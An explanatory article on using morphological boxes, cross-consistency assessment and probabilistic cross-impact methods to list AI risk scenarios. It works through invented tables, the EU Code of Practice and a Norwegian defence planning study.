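# Morphological analysis and cross-impact methods for listing AI risk scenarios

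## Why cross factors systematically instead of brainstorming scenarios?

Morphological analysis and cross-impact methods are two families of techniques for deciding which scenarios a risk assessment should consider. A scenario is a description of how events or conditions could combine, often in a way that leads to harm. In morphological analysis, analysts list the factors that could vary and the forms each could take, then consider every combination. Cross-impact methods add judgments about how the factors influence one another, to work out which combinations are consistent or how likely they are. Planners have used both for decades in fields such as energy and defence, and some researchers now apply them to the future of AI. The obvious alternative is to ask a group of knowledgeable people what could go wrong. This takes less effort and often works, so the systematic approach needs a justification.

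### An unlisted scenario counts as zero

The justification starts from the way analysts calculate risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each scenario $s_i$ gets a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

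$$R=\{(s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i)\},\quad i=1,\dots,N$$

To find the chance of damage at or above some level $x$, the analyst adds up the probabilities of all the listed scenarios that are at least that bad:

$$P(\text{damage}\ge x)=\sum_{i:\;x_i\ge x}p_i$$

The addition works only if the scenarios are mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in two rows. Repeating it for every $x$ gives a curve. Kaplan and Garrick insisted on keeping the curve because they thought "probability times consequence" was a misleading definition of risk, since it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance.

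Each of these summaries is a sum over a list of scenarios, so a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to it. Suppose an analyst has found two ways in which a system could kill more than a thousand people, with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, but has missed a third with a probability of 0.004. The calculated risk is 0.003, the true risk is 0.007, and the analyst can't detect the gap from the calculation. If the listed probabilities are right, an incomplete list can only make the risk look smaller than it is.

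Critics made roughly this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, the US government's 1975 assessment of nuclear accidents. They argued that any real list of scenarios is finite, and that the worry is about the ones nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the method had this limitation, but denied that it was an argument against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same limitation. They proposed adding a row called "other" for every scenario not yet on the list, and estimating its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. The available evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the "other" row has happened so far.

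The strength of that evidence depends on the length of the record. If no surprise occurs in $T$ years, the usual 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about $3/T$ a year. After three thousand reactor-years without a surprise, the bound is about one per thousand reactor-years. For a kind of AI system in its third year of use, it is about one a year. Even a well-estimated "other" row doesn't describe any specific scenario, so nobody can design a safeguard against it.

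Engineers use the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about a risk estimate that arises because the analysis left out some scenarios. NUREG-1855, a guidance document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), divides it into two parts. Some contributors to risk are known but left out, as when a plant's model ignores earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. Analysts can address these with a bounding calculation, which assumes the worst about the omitted item and checks whether it would matter. Other contributors are unknown, so analysts can't bound them, and the NRC relies on safety margins and similar precautions instead. The problem persists even for nuclear plants, where quantitative risk analysis is most mature. Looking back on that work, Garrick identified incompleteness as the criticism that stands out over all others.

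### Why AI developers need scenario lists

AI developers are far behind the nuclear industry here, and some of them now have a formal reason to catch up. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission released its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. Providers may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to begin a year later.

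The part on scenarios covers only the most capable models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. In the copy of the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, signatories first identify a model's "systemic" risks, roughly the large-scale harms specific to the most advanced capabilities. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.2, signatories then develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, and the number of scenarios and their level of detail must also be "appropriate". Under Measure 3.3, they build state-of-the-art risk models on those scenarios, and they describe the results in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body. Anything omitted from the scenarios can therefore also be missing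 from the report the regulator relies on.

The requirement does not specify a method. An appendix lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities of a model, 10 propensities, and 13 features covering its properties, release and surroundings. The glossary defines a source as something that might give rise to risk "alone or in combination with other factors", but signatories must decide for themselves how to combine these sources. Whether a company brainstormed five scenarios per risk or crossed all 37 sources, it could argue that its number of scenarios was appropriate.

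People listing AI risk scenarios have little published work to copy. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) divide risk modelling into two tasks, building scenarios that lead from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and how severe they are. They judge the public examples of AI risk scenarios helpful but "not yet comprehensive". Most cover only one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and few trace the whole chain from hazard to harm.

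The general literature on risk assessment describes tools but does little to recommend any of them. The current edition of the standard catalogue, IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Risk management* (2019), has an entry for cross-impact analysis but no separate entry for morphological analysis. It lists cross-impact analysis under techniques for analysing dependencies and interactions, rather than those for identifying risk, while brainstorming comes under eliciting views from stakeholders and experts. The annex describing the techniques is informative only, so nobody is obliged to use them. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the selection is not exhaustive and does not imply a recommendation of any technique's efficacy.

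Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, started from that catalogue when they looked for techniques that AI companies could borrow from other industries. They rated cross-impact analysis "encouraged", the weakest of the three grades in their table. They rated risk classifications and the Delphi technique, which pools expert forecasts over several anonymous rounds, "strongly recommended". Official and semi-official guidance thus permits systematic crossing but never requires it, so the case for it has to rest on whether it works.

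### What brainstorming does well

The IEC's *Risk assessment standards* page describes formal brainstorming as a process in which participants' ideas stimulate one another and all criticism is held back for a separate stage. This section compares crossing factors with free brainstorming, which means asking people to name scenarios without a table of factors to work through. The two approaches overlap a little in practice. The IEC also describes a "structured what if technique", in which a facilitator prompts a workshop with preset guidewords such as timing or amount, which work somewhat like the factors in a table.

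Free brainstorming is fast. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Brainstorming* guide, from Cambridge, says a session of about 30 minutes is sufficient, which would barely be enough time to agree on the column headings of a serious table. Brainstorming also produces stories. Somebody who describes how an attack might unfold supplies motives, an order of events and perhaps the moment when an alert employee could have stopped it, all of which a risk modeller needs. Finally, brainstorming has no fixed frame, so participants can name dangers that a table would miss because nobody thought to make a column for the factors involved.

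The weakness of brainstorming is that nobody can tell how much is missing. Koessler and Schuett mention one brainstormed list of sources of existential risk from AI, by Kokotajlo and Wei, and call it "extensive but unstructured". Such a list may be excellent, but a reader has no total to compare it with and so can't tell whether it contains most of the important items or a tenth of them. Building on one another's ideas makes a session productive, but it can also keep the whole group on one line of thought. Experimenters have measured how much people leave out of such lists, and people are poor judges of their own omissions.

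### Factors, states and configurations

A table supplies the missing total, at least for whatever the table contains. Here is a small one, invented for illustration:

| Who controls the model | What the model can reach | Who checks its actions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A closed test environment | A person, before each action |
| A government agency | The open internet | Nobody |
| A thief | An industrial control system | |

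Each column is a factor, one thing that can vary between scenarios. Each entry below the heading is a state, one of the values the factor can take. In other literatures, a factor may be called a parameter, a dimension or a critical uncertainty, and the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* uses "descriptor". The whole table is a morphological field, or Zwicky box, after the astronomer Fritz Zwicky. One state chosen from every column makes a configuration.

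Some writers treat a configuration and a scenario as the same thing. *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, by Salo, Tosoni and colleagues, defines scenarios as combinations of outcomes of the relevant uncertainty factors. Keeping the two separate is useful. "The developer, an industrial control system, nobody" is a configuration. It becomes a scenario when someone explains how a developer came to connect an unsupervised model to a factory, and what happened next. People meeting to discuss stolen models would miss this kind of configuration because they would start with the thief.

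The number of configurations is the product of the numbers of states. With $k$ factors that have $n_1, n_2, \dots, n_k$ states,

$$\text{configurations}=n_1\times n_2\times\dots\times n_k$$

which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 for the small table. Pairs of states from different factors follow another rule. For every two factors, multiply their numbers of states, and then add up the results:

$$\text{pairs of states}=\sum_{i<j}n_i\,n_j$$

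That gives 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. In a tiny table the pairs outnumber the configurations. The order soon reverses, as a count for factors with only two states, yes and no, makes plain:

| Yes/no factors | Configurations | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 760 |

Each additional yes/no factor doubles the number of configurations but adds only four pairs for each factor already in the table. At one minute per judgment, a panel working day and night would need about two years to judge every configuration of the twenty-factor table, but under 13 hours to judge every pair. Treating the 37 risk sources in the EU Code as simply present or absent gives about 137 billion configurations but only 2,664 pairs. The methods are practicable because experts need to judge only the pairs. A computer then applies their judgments to the configurations,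 for instance by removing each one that contains an impossible pair.

Knowing the total also lets one measure coverage, the share of the relevant scenarios, or of the pairs of states, that a chosen set represents. Three of the 18 configurations in the small table are a sixth of the total. Each contains three pairs, so together they can cover up to nine of the 21 pairs, or 43 percent. Since the same selection gives two different figures, a claim of "good coverage" means little unless its author says which total it refers to. Neither figure measures coverage of everything that could happen, because nobody has a complete list of possible events.

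### Reaching new scenarios and keeping them

Crossing factors is worth the labour only if the table produces scenarios that people would not have named without it, and if those scenarios remain after the list is shortened. Discussions of these methods easily conflate the two conditions. The list has to be shortened because no one can read a million configurations, let alone write a story for each.

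A team can build a broad table and still select poorly from it, or the reverse. A twenty-factor table contains many combinations that no meeting would produce, but they are useful only if someone examines them. If the team writes up the dozen that look most plausible to it, those may be the same dozen it would have named in a brainstorming session. An impeccable selection procedure can also fail if the table's columns contain only what everyone was already worried about.

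The two questions also need different evidence. A computer can largely calculate what is lost by shortening the list, because it can compare the selection with the full list. Testing whether a table helps people find new scenarios requires an experiment in which some people use one and others don't, along with an independent way to judge which of their scenarios were worth having.

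## How does a morphological box generate combinations and remove the inconsistent ones?

Fritz Zwicky expected the analyst to examine every configuration. He had no shortcut for reducing the list, but his early tables were small enough to examine in full. Álvarez and Ritchey (2015) recount in *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* that in 1948 he listed the features a telescope could have, such as its recording device and the way light interacts with its optical parts, and proposed analysing the performance of every resulting type. His 1962 table of propulsion systems had six factors and 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 configurations, few enough for a determined specialist to examine. Álvarez and Ritchey point out that the specialist has two conflicting tasks: discarding combinations that can't exist, and staying open to strange ones that nobody had imagined.

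Bigger tables have too many configurations to judge one by one. In the 1990s, Sweden's defence research agency used ten factors to study the future of the country's bomb shelters, which gave more than 100,000 configurations. Analysts judged pairs of states instead. Tom Ritchey, who worked at the agency, called this step cross-consistency assessment. In *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie und Policy Analysis* (1998), he credits it to Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland, who arrived at it independently while working on future scenarios. Ritchey's group had set out to extend ordinary typologies and, according to his *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* (2009), thought they were doing something new until they learned of Zwicky's work. In 1995 they added software that applies the pair judgments to the whole table. By 2009 analysts had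 used it in some 80 projects, many of them for the Swedish armed forces.

### Working through a small table

The procedure starts with a question, for instance how someone could deliberately use an advanced AI model to cause harm. The analysts then choose factors and states that together describe an answer, as in this invented table:

| Actor | Model access | Target | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Hosted, with safeguards | Private persons | Money |
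| Criminal group | Open weights | A company | Disruption |
| State | Stolen weights | The power grid | Espionage |

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and try to remove the developer's safeguards. Open weights are weights that the developer has published.

The states of a factor should cover every possibility without overlapping. This table does not, since it has no place for a terrorist network or a government ministry. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, advises panels to list even doubtful states at this stage and decide whether they belong when judging pairs. If two neighbouring states get identical marks throughout, the panel can merge them. If a state is incompatible with everything in another column, the Swedish software requires the panel to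 add an entry such as "none of the above" to that column. Otherwise, the state would disappear from every configuration merely because the column was incomplete.

Four factors with three states each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 configurations. The factors form six pairs, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, so the panel has 54 pairs of states to judge. A facilitator takes the panel through one block at a time, where a block is the nine cells for two factors, such as actor and access. The panel first decides whether the two factors constrain each other directly. If not, it leaves the block blank; otherwise, it judges whether the two states in each cell can coexist. The panel doesn't have to say which state influences the other, which is the main difference from cross-impact analysis.

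Suppose the panel rules out three pairs. It rules out "individual" with "stolen weights" because one person couldn't steal from a well-guarded developer. It also rules out "state" with "money", because governments can raise taxes, and "private persons" with "disruption", because disrupting a household seems a pointless use of an advanced model. A computer then removes every configuration that contains any of these pairs.

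The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Each struck pair fixes two of the four factors and leaves the other two free, so 3 × 3 = 9 configurations contain it. Three struck pairs would remove 27 if no configuration contained more than one of them. One does: an individual with stolen weights who wants to disrupt the lives of private persons. No other double can occur, because an actor can't be both an individual and a state, and a configuration has only one aim. So the total to remove is 26, and

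$$81-(9+9+9)+1=55$$

configurations survive. Of these, 24 involve a criminal group, 16 an individual and 15 a state.

The panel can also use the list of surviving combinations to answer questions. If it fixes "state" and "private persons", the only aim left is espionage. This implies that states attack private persons only to spy on them, which no panel member said. The implication follows from two strikes made in different blocks, and it is false, since some governments steal money online. The panel can at least trace such an error to the mark that caused it.

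Real tables work the same way on a larger scale. One that Ritchey describes combines climate scenarios with regions of the world, physical consequences and types of conflict. The user can select warming of 6 to 8 degrees, a sea-level rise of 70 to 80 centimetres and southern Europe, then read off the possible effects on society. Changing the region to the Baltic gives milder effects. Another table links tactical situations to weapons systems, and the user can start with either a situation or a weapon to find suitable matches.

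### Three grounds for striking a pair

Ritchey distinguishes three kinds of reason for ruling a pair out. One is logical contradiction, which depends only on what the words mean. In the bomb-shelter study, for example, the policy option of giving everyone in Sweden shelters of the same quality contradicts the geographical priority of building only in the largest cities. In most tables, logical contradictions account for only a small portion of the pairs ruled out.

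An empirical strike depends on knowledge of the world. In a study of disaster planning for a research centre in Kobe, the panel ruled out preventing earthquakes as a strategy, though reducing the damage through building codes remained possible. Ritchey adds that earthquakes can't be prevented "yet". That qualifier matters because an empirical strike can go out of date as knowledge changes, even if nobody edits the table. All three strikes in the AI example are empirical.

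A normative strike depends on what people consider acceptable or sensible. In a study of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for accidents with hazardous materials, fire chiefs and engineers said it was possible to supply almost every service with specialised equipment, but they ruled out doing so without proper training because that would waste expensive equipment. Ritchey mentions that such mismatches had already caused problems.

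That strike makes sense when designing a rescue service, but it would be a serious error when listing what could go wrong, because a crew with equipment it can't operate is exactly the case to worry about. A table of risks has little use for normative strikes, since an event being unacceptable is a reason to keep it. Ritchey (2022) says in *General Morphological Analysis* that panels must use normative constraints with care and label them clearly. In a risk assessment, the labels let an analyst remove those constraints again.

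Excluding pairs on empirical grounds also carries a risk, because those grounds cover pairs that a panel considers highly improbable as well as those it considers impossible. Removing improbable pairs can take rare disasters off the list before anyone estimates their probability. The Swedish software partly addresses this. Besides marks for a good fit and for an impossible pair, it has a third mark, "K", for pairs that are possible but unlikely or far-fetched, and an analyst can include or exclude the configurations that contain a K. A cautious panel would reserve the impossible mark for pairs whose exclusion it could defend to a hostile audience. Ritchey tells panels to write down their reasons as they go, since people will ask for them later.

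Panels new to the technique tend to strike too many pairs. Ritchey traces this to indirect connections, in which two factors seem to constrain each other only because a third constrains both. Suppose a panel believes that an individual can't get stolen weights and that nobody can attack a power grid without them. It may also strike the pair "individual" and "power grid". While both beliefs hold, this extra strike removes no further combinations. But if the panel later decides that an individual could get stolen weights, the extra strike will still exclude an individual attacking the grid, and nobody may remember why.

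Judging whether pairs of states are consistent also tests the table itself. Two experts who seemed to agree on a column heading may discover that they meant different things by it when they have to decide whether "open weights" is compatible with a state in another column. Ritchey calls the first attempt at judging a "garbage detector" and expects the group to go back and redefine states or whole factors afterward.

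### How much of the table disappears

Ritchey reports that this procedure can reduce a typical table "by 90% or even 99%". In 1998 he wrote that it usually removed 99 percent or more of the combinations, and in his 2015 paper he wrote that between 1 and 10 percent remain for most tables. These figures are a practitioner's impressions from his own projects, and he doesn't offer a survey. He makes an exception for tables about the distant future, where a panel can't confidently rule out much and a large part of the table often remains.

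The AI example lost only 32 percent. It has few factors, and the number of factors matters a great deal. A configuration with $n$ factors contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and it survives only if the panel has struck none of them. If the panel struck a share $p$ of all pairs at random, each pair in a configuration would escape with probability $1-p$, so the expected share of survivors would be about

$$(1-p)^{\,n(n-1)/2}$$

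The exponent grows roughly with the square of the number of factors, which gives these shares:

| Share of pairs struck | 4 factors (6 pairs each) | 9 factors (36 pairs each) | 14 factors (91 pairs each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 48% | 16% |
| 5% | 74% | 16% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 2.3% | 0.007% |

A reduction of 99 percent is therefore no evidence that a panel judged well, because striking out pairs at random can have the same effect. In a table with fourteen factors, randomly striking out 5 percent of the pairs would remove about 99 percent of the configurations. With seven factors, striking out 10 percent of the pairs would remove about 90 percent of the configurations, and striking out 20 percent would remove about 99 percent.

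The list of surviving configurations can be long even when only a small share survives. If every factor has four states and $p$ = 5 percent, nine factors give 262,144 configurations, of which about 41,000 (16 percent) survive. Fourteen factors give 268 million, of which about 2.5 million (under 1 percent) survive, roughly sixty times as many to read.

The formula is only a rough guide, because panels don't strike pairs at random. Kempf (2015), in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Passau, works through a table for planning a holiday. It has six factors, including duration, distance and cost, and 16,200 configurations. Kempf struck 43 of its 397 pairs, or 11 percent. The formula gives a survival rate of 18 percent, but 29 percent survived, or 4,641 configurations. More survived because the struck pairs were concentrated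 on a few states. "No accommodation", for example, is incompatible with every trip longer than a day, with long distances, with flying and with high costs. A two-week trip by plane to another continent with no accommodation therefore contains several struck pairs, but they remove only one configuration.

### Contradictions that no pair reveals

Many of those 4,641 holidays are still impossible. One is a stay of one to two weeks in an all-inclusive hotel for between 250 and 500 euros. Each pair of these states is consistent, because a stay of that length can cost that little if the travellers camp, a weekend in an all-inclusive hotel can also cost that little, and people can spend one to two weeks in such a hotel if they pay more. Only the three states together are contradictory, so a panel that judges two states at a time will never find the contradiction.

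Kempf tried to measure how much this matters. He picked out the trios of factors that seemed likely to conflict, judged 678 of the 1,958 remaining triples of states, and ruled out 144. That left 1,786 holidays, so over 60 percent of the configurations that had passed the pair check contained a contradiction among three states. We can't infer the usual proportion from this figure, because it comes from one student's judgments about one toy problem, which he chose and in which cost depends on almost everything else. But it does show that passing the pair check is weak evidence that a configuration is possible.

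After the pair check, it would be quicker to read the remaining configurations, as Rhyne does, than to judge all the triples, then all the quadruples and so on. The holiday table still contained 5,645 quadruples and 8,152 quintuples after that check, more than the number of complete configurations. In a case Kempf cites, Rhyne's pair check had cut 189,000 configurations to fewer than 100, which can be read in an afternoon. For tables with thousands of configurations left, Kempf recommends his own compromise of judging triples only in selected trios of factors. Six factors have just 20 trios, so choosing among them is quick.

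A panel that removes a three-way contradiction by ruling out a pair of values does more harm than if it left the contradiction in. Suppose the experts in the AI example decide that an individual limited to a hosted model with safeguards couldn't attack the power grid. Three of the 55 remaining configurations match this description, one for each aim. Ruling out "individual" with "power grid" would remove them, but also three attacks by individuals using open weights. Ruling out "hosted, with safeguards" with "power grid" would also remove five configurations that the panel had no objection to, all involving criminal groups or states. Keeping the three impossible configurations adds some reading time, but removing possible ones leaves them out of the calculated risk, as if the panel had never thought of them.

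The limitation is easiest to see in a graph where each state is a dot and a line joins two dots whenever their states belong to different factors and the panel considers them compatible. A clique is a set of dots in which every two are joined. States of the same factor are never joined, so a clique contains at most one state per factor, and the surviving combinations of a table with $n$ factors are exactly its cliques of $n$ dots. The AI example has 12 dots, 54 − 3 = 51 lines and 55 cliques of four. In a three-way contradiction, three states are compatible in pairs but not all together, so they form a triangle whose lines are all correct. The only way to exclude the triangle from the graph is to erase one of its lines, which would also remove cliques that should survive.

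A morphological table is an example of what computer scientists call a constraint satisfaction problem. The factors are the variables, their states are the possible values, and the struck pairs are the constraints on which values may occur together. The surviving configurations are the solutions, which give every variable a value without breaking a constraint. In general, even deciding whether any solution exists is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. This is rarely a problem for a panel, because a computer can test every configuration of an ordinary table. On a larger table, a program can fill in one factor at a time and backtrack whenever it reaches a struck pair, which rules out every configuration that begins the same way. Software could also easily handle struck triples, since the theory allows constraints on three or more variables,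 but the panel has limited time to judge them.

### Norway's defence scenarios

Iver Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes a complete application. For the Norwegian Chief of Defence's 2007 planning study, Johansen and a small group of experts asked what external security challenges Norway might face. They split this into four simpler questions, which became the factors: who might threaten the country, with what goal, by what method and with what means. For the actors and goals, they chose the extremes first and then filled in the middle. The four actors range from a state to an individual, with networks and business enterprises between them, and the four goals range from regime change to economic gain. With eight methods and six kinds of means, the table had 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 configurations and 176 pairs of values.

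The group struck about two-thirds of the pairs, an extraordinary share compared with the examples above, and it explains how a table with only four factors could shrink by more than 98 percent. Twelve configurations survived. Johansen grouped them into six classes:

| Scenario class | Survivors | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic attack | 1 | A state seizes part of the territory with large forces to win political concessions |
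| Limited attack | 3 | A state uses limited force to seize an area, deny access to one, or hit infrastructure or civilians |
| Coercive diplomacy | 2 | A state applies pressure through a show of force or economic sanctions |
| Terrorist attack | 3 | A network or individuals attack infrastructure or civilians for political ends |
| Criminality | 2 | A business or individuals break the law for profit |
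| Military peacetime operations | 1 | A state conducts exercises or gathers intelligence |

Each class stands for many specific cases. Planners use the classes to decide what kinds of tasks the armed forces must be able to perform. They then write detailed cases, with routes of advance and timetables, to work out how large the forces need to be.

The exclusion that most shaped the result was that of a state taking military control of Norway's entire territory. Johansen concedes that this pair would be valid in general, but the group could identify only one candidate, Russia, and judged that the necessary build-up would take long enough for Norway and NATO to get a defending force into place. This also ruled out regime change, which the group thought would require full control of the territory. The two most extreme entries in the table, one a goal and the other a method, were therefore removed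 because of a single assessment of Russia's military capacity. That assessment may have been correct, but it could become outdated, and a planner who sees only the six classes wouldn't know that the list depends on it. The group also excluded the pairing of "state" with "economic gain", much as the panel did in the AI example.

Johansen writes that the surviving configurations contain "all possible security challenges" to Norway, and that the classification ensures that every general type of challenge is represented. At the end of the article, however, he says that "we cannot" be certain that no scenario lies outside the table. His claim is defensible only in the narrower sense that each of the 768 configurations either belongs to a class or contains a pair that the group marked as inconsistent. Completeness in this sense depends on the four factors, their states and some 120 judgments that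 a pair can't occur.

Still, readers can check those judgments one by one, which they can't do with the omissions from a brainstormed list. Someone who disagrees about Russia can find the cell, change it and see which combinations return. Johansen warns that changing any pair would alter the outcome and recommends testing alternative marks. In 1998, Ritchey planned a broader test, in which different groups would judge identical tables and then compare their marks. In the AI example, removing the strike on "state" with "money" raises the number of surviving combinations from 55 to 64, and all nine additions are governments using AI to get money.

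## How do cross-impact methods based on probabilities work, and where do they fail?

In probabilistic cross-impact methods, experts estimate how likely each event is and how much its probability changes if another event occurs. A risk calculation requires knowing how often states occur together, but when a panel marks a pair of states as consistent, it records only that the two can coexist.

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised the approach in 1966. Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces it to the question of whether a forecast could be based on people's perceptions of how future events interact. They first applied it in a card game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. Each card named an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they followed the instructions on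 the back of the card, such as raising the probability of event 12 by 10 percent. The events that had happened by the end made up the scenario. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes the best investment was in a different event that would raise the desired one's probability.

In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed a computer to play by almost the same rules, and their paper that year introduced the cross-impact method. The program played a thousand times and counted how often each event occurred. Helmer continued to work with games, as in *Cross-Impact Gaming Applied to Global Resources* (1978).

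### One run, step by step

Take two invented events for the next five years. In event A, someone steals the weights of a leading AI model. In event B, attackers use AI to shut down a power grid. Experts put the probability of A at 0.4 and that of B at 0.3. They also say that B would have a probability of 0.6 if A occurred, written P(B|A) = 0.6. An event is a factor with only two states, so the two events give four configurations, which cross-impact writers call scenarios:

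| Scenario | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| A without B | 0.4 − 0.24 | 0.16 |
| B without A | 0.3 − 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Neither | 1 − 0.24 − 0.16 − 0.06 | 0.54 |

It follows that B has a probability of 0.06/0.6 = 0.1 if A doesn't occur.

Two events don't need a computer, but most studies include between 10 and 40. The version that Gordon described in 1994 works with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. B starts with odds of 0.3/0.7 = 0.43. If A occurs, the odds rise to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so A multiplies them by 3.5. If A doesn't occur, they fall to 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, a factor of 0.26. A run then goes like this:

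1. The program picks an event at random, say A.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.27. The number is below 0.4, so A occurs.
3. It multiplies the odds of B by 3.5, which raises B's probability from 0.3 to 0.6.
4. It moves on to B and draws 0.71. The number is above 0.6, so B doesn't occur.
5. It records "A without B", restores the original probabilities and starts again.

Over many thousands of runs, the shares of the four scenarios approach those in the table. The share of runs containing B is its revised probability, which is still 0.3 here because the judgments are consistent. Analysts can then change an entry, for instance to represent better security at AI developers, and rerun the program to see which other events become more or less likely.

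The 1968 program adjusted probabilities by a cruder rule. If one event occurred, another event's probability moved from $P$ to

$$P' = P \pm s\,P(1-P)$$

where $s$, between 0 and 1, stood for the strength of the influence and the time it had to act. Selwyn Enzer, another early developer of the method, objected that this prevented any large increase for an unlikely event. Even at full strength, the rule can't quite double a probability. An attack with a probability of 0.001 could rise to about 0.002, even if the experts believed that stolen weights would make it a hundred times likelier. Odds have no such ceiling: multiplying them by 100 takes 0.001 to 0.091.

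Simulations also need many runs to capture rare scenarios. A scenario with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, raise this objection to the early simulations because rare scenarios can have the worst consequences. Faster computers have mostly solved this problem, but they don't correct errors in the judgments used as inputs.

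### Judgments that can't all be true

Suppose the experts had answered P(B|A) = 0.9. Then A and B together would have a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, which is more than the 0.3 they gave to B in total. That can't be right, since every future that contains both events also contains B. The limits on a coherent answer are

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{P(A)+P(B)-1}{P(A)}\right)\ \le\ P(B\mid A)\ \le\ \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}\right)$$

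which here allows anything from 0 to 0.75. The lower limit matters when both events are likely. In Gordon's example, one event occurs in 50 of 100 imagined futures and another in 60, so they must coincide in at least 10.

The arithmetic shows that one of the three numbers is wrong, but not which one. Gordon leaves the experts to work that out and considers what they learn from doing so a major benefit of the exercise. But the experts may have been answering a different question. In the earliest applications, they judged each event on the assumption that the others had not occurred. If 0.3 is the probability of B without A, the three numbers are consistent, and the overall probability of B is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54, which makes a grid attack more likely than not.

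Staying within the limits isn't enough either. The probability of A and B together must come out the same whichever event one starts from:

$$P(A)\,P(B\mid A)=P(B)\,P(A\mid B)$$

Gordon's own sample matrix, on the future of the chemical industry, breaks this rule. It gives a probability of 0.25 to computers taking over much of chemical research and 0.20 to returns on conventional research declining. According to the matrix, the first event would cut the probability of the second to 0.05, while the second would raise the probability of the first to 0.50. Each judgment passes the test of limits on its own, but the first implies that the chance of both events is 0.0125 (0.25 × 0.05), while the second implies that it is 0.10 (0.20 × 0.50), eight times as high.

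The two judgments are sensible as claims about causes. Falling returns could push companies towards computers, and computers could then restore the returns. But conditional probabilities don't have a direction in the way causes do. If learning that A happened makes B more likely, learning that B happened must also make A more likely. An expert asked "if this event occurs, what is the new probability of that one?" will naturally think about causes, but the program treats the answer as a conditional probability.

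Roponen and Salo avoid this particular conflict by asking how many times likelier one event becomes when another is known to occur. That multiplier is

$$C=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

and it is the same in both directions. In the example, it is 0.24/(0.4 × 0.3) = 2, so stolen weights double the probability of a grid attack and a grid attack doubles the probability that someone has stolen weights. One question per pair is enough, which reduces the number for ten events from 90 to 45. Experts can still contradict themselves. In Roponen and Salo's invented example of an island's electricity supply, plausible-looking multipliers produced joint probabilities that added up to 1.014.

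Processing events in random order causes a further error, which appears in two tests that Gordon ran on the chemical matrix. In the first, he made it certain that computers would take over research. By the experts' estimates, this should have cut the probability of declining returns from 0.20 to 0.05, but the program gave 0.13. In the second, he made government intervention in innovation certain, which should have raised the same probability to 0.40, but the program gave 0.29. All eight results he reports for the other events lie within 0.01 of the midpoint between the initial probability and the experts' conditional one. This happens because in half the runs the program determines the outcome of the affected event before it reaches the certain one, so the certain event has no effect on it. A planner relying on these results would underestimate the effect of a policy by about half. Processing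 the certain event first would correct the error.

Because of such difficulties, Jackson and Lawton, in *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976), rejected the method as a quantitative technique in its form at the time. They still recommended it for provoking discussion and said some results could serve as a rough guide. Gordon, who co-developed the method, concedes that nobody has proved people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones. The work is also tedious. Forty events require 1,560 conditional judgments, and people are likely to lose concentration before they finish.

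### Why pairs don't settle the scenarios

Perfectly coherent experts would still leave a gap. Imagine three safeguards on an AI system, each with a probability of 0.5 of failing. For every two of them, the experts judge the probability that both fail to be 0.25, as if they were unrelated. A disaster happens only if all three fail. These distributions all agree with every one of those judgments:

| Scenarios | First | Second | Third |
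|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Exactly two fail | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Exactly one fails | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| None fails | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The probability of the disaster could be anywhere from zero to one in four, and further questions about single safeguards or pairs of safeguards would not narrow that range. Pairwise consistency checks miss three-way contradictions for the same reason.

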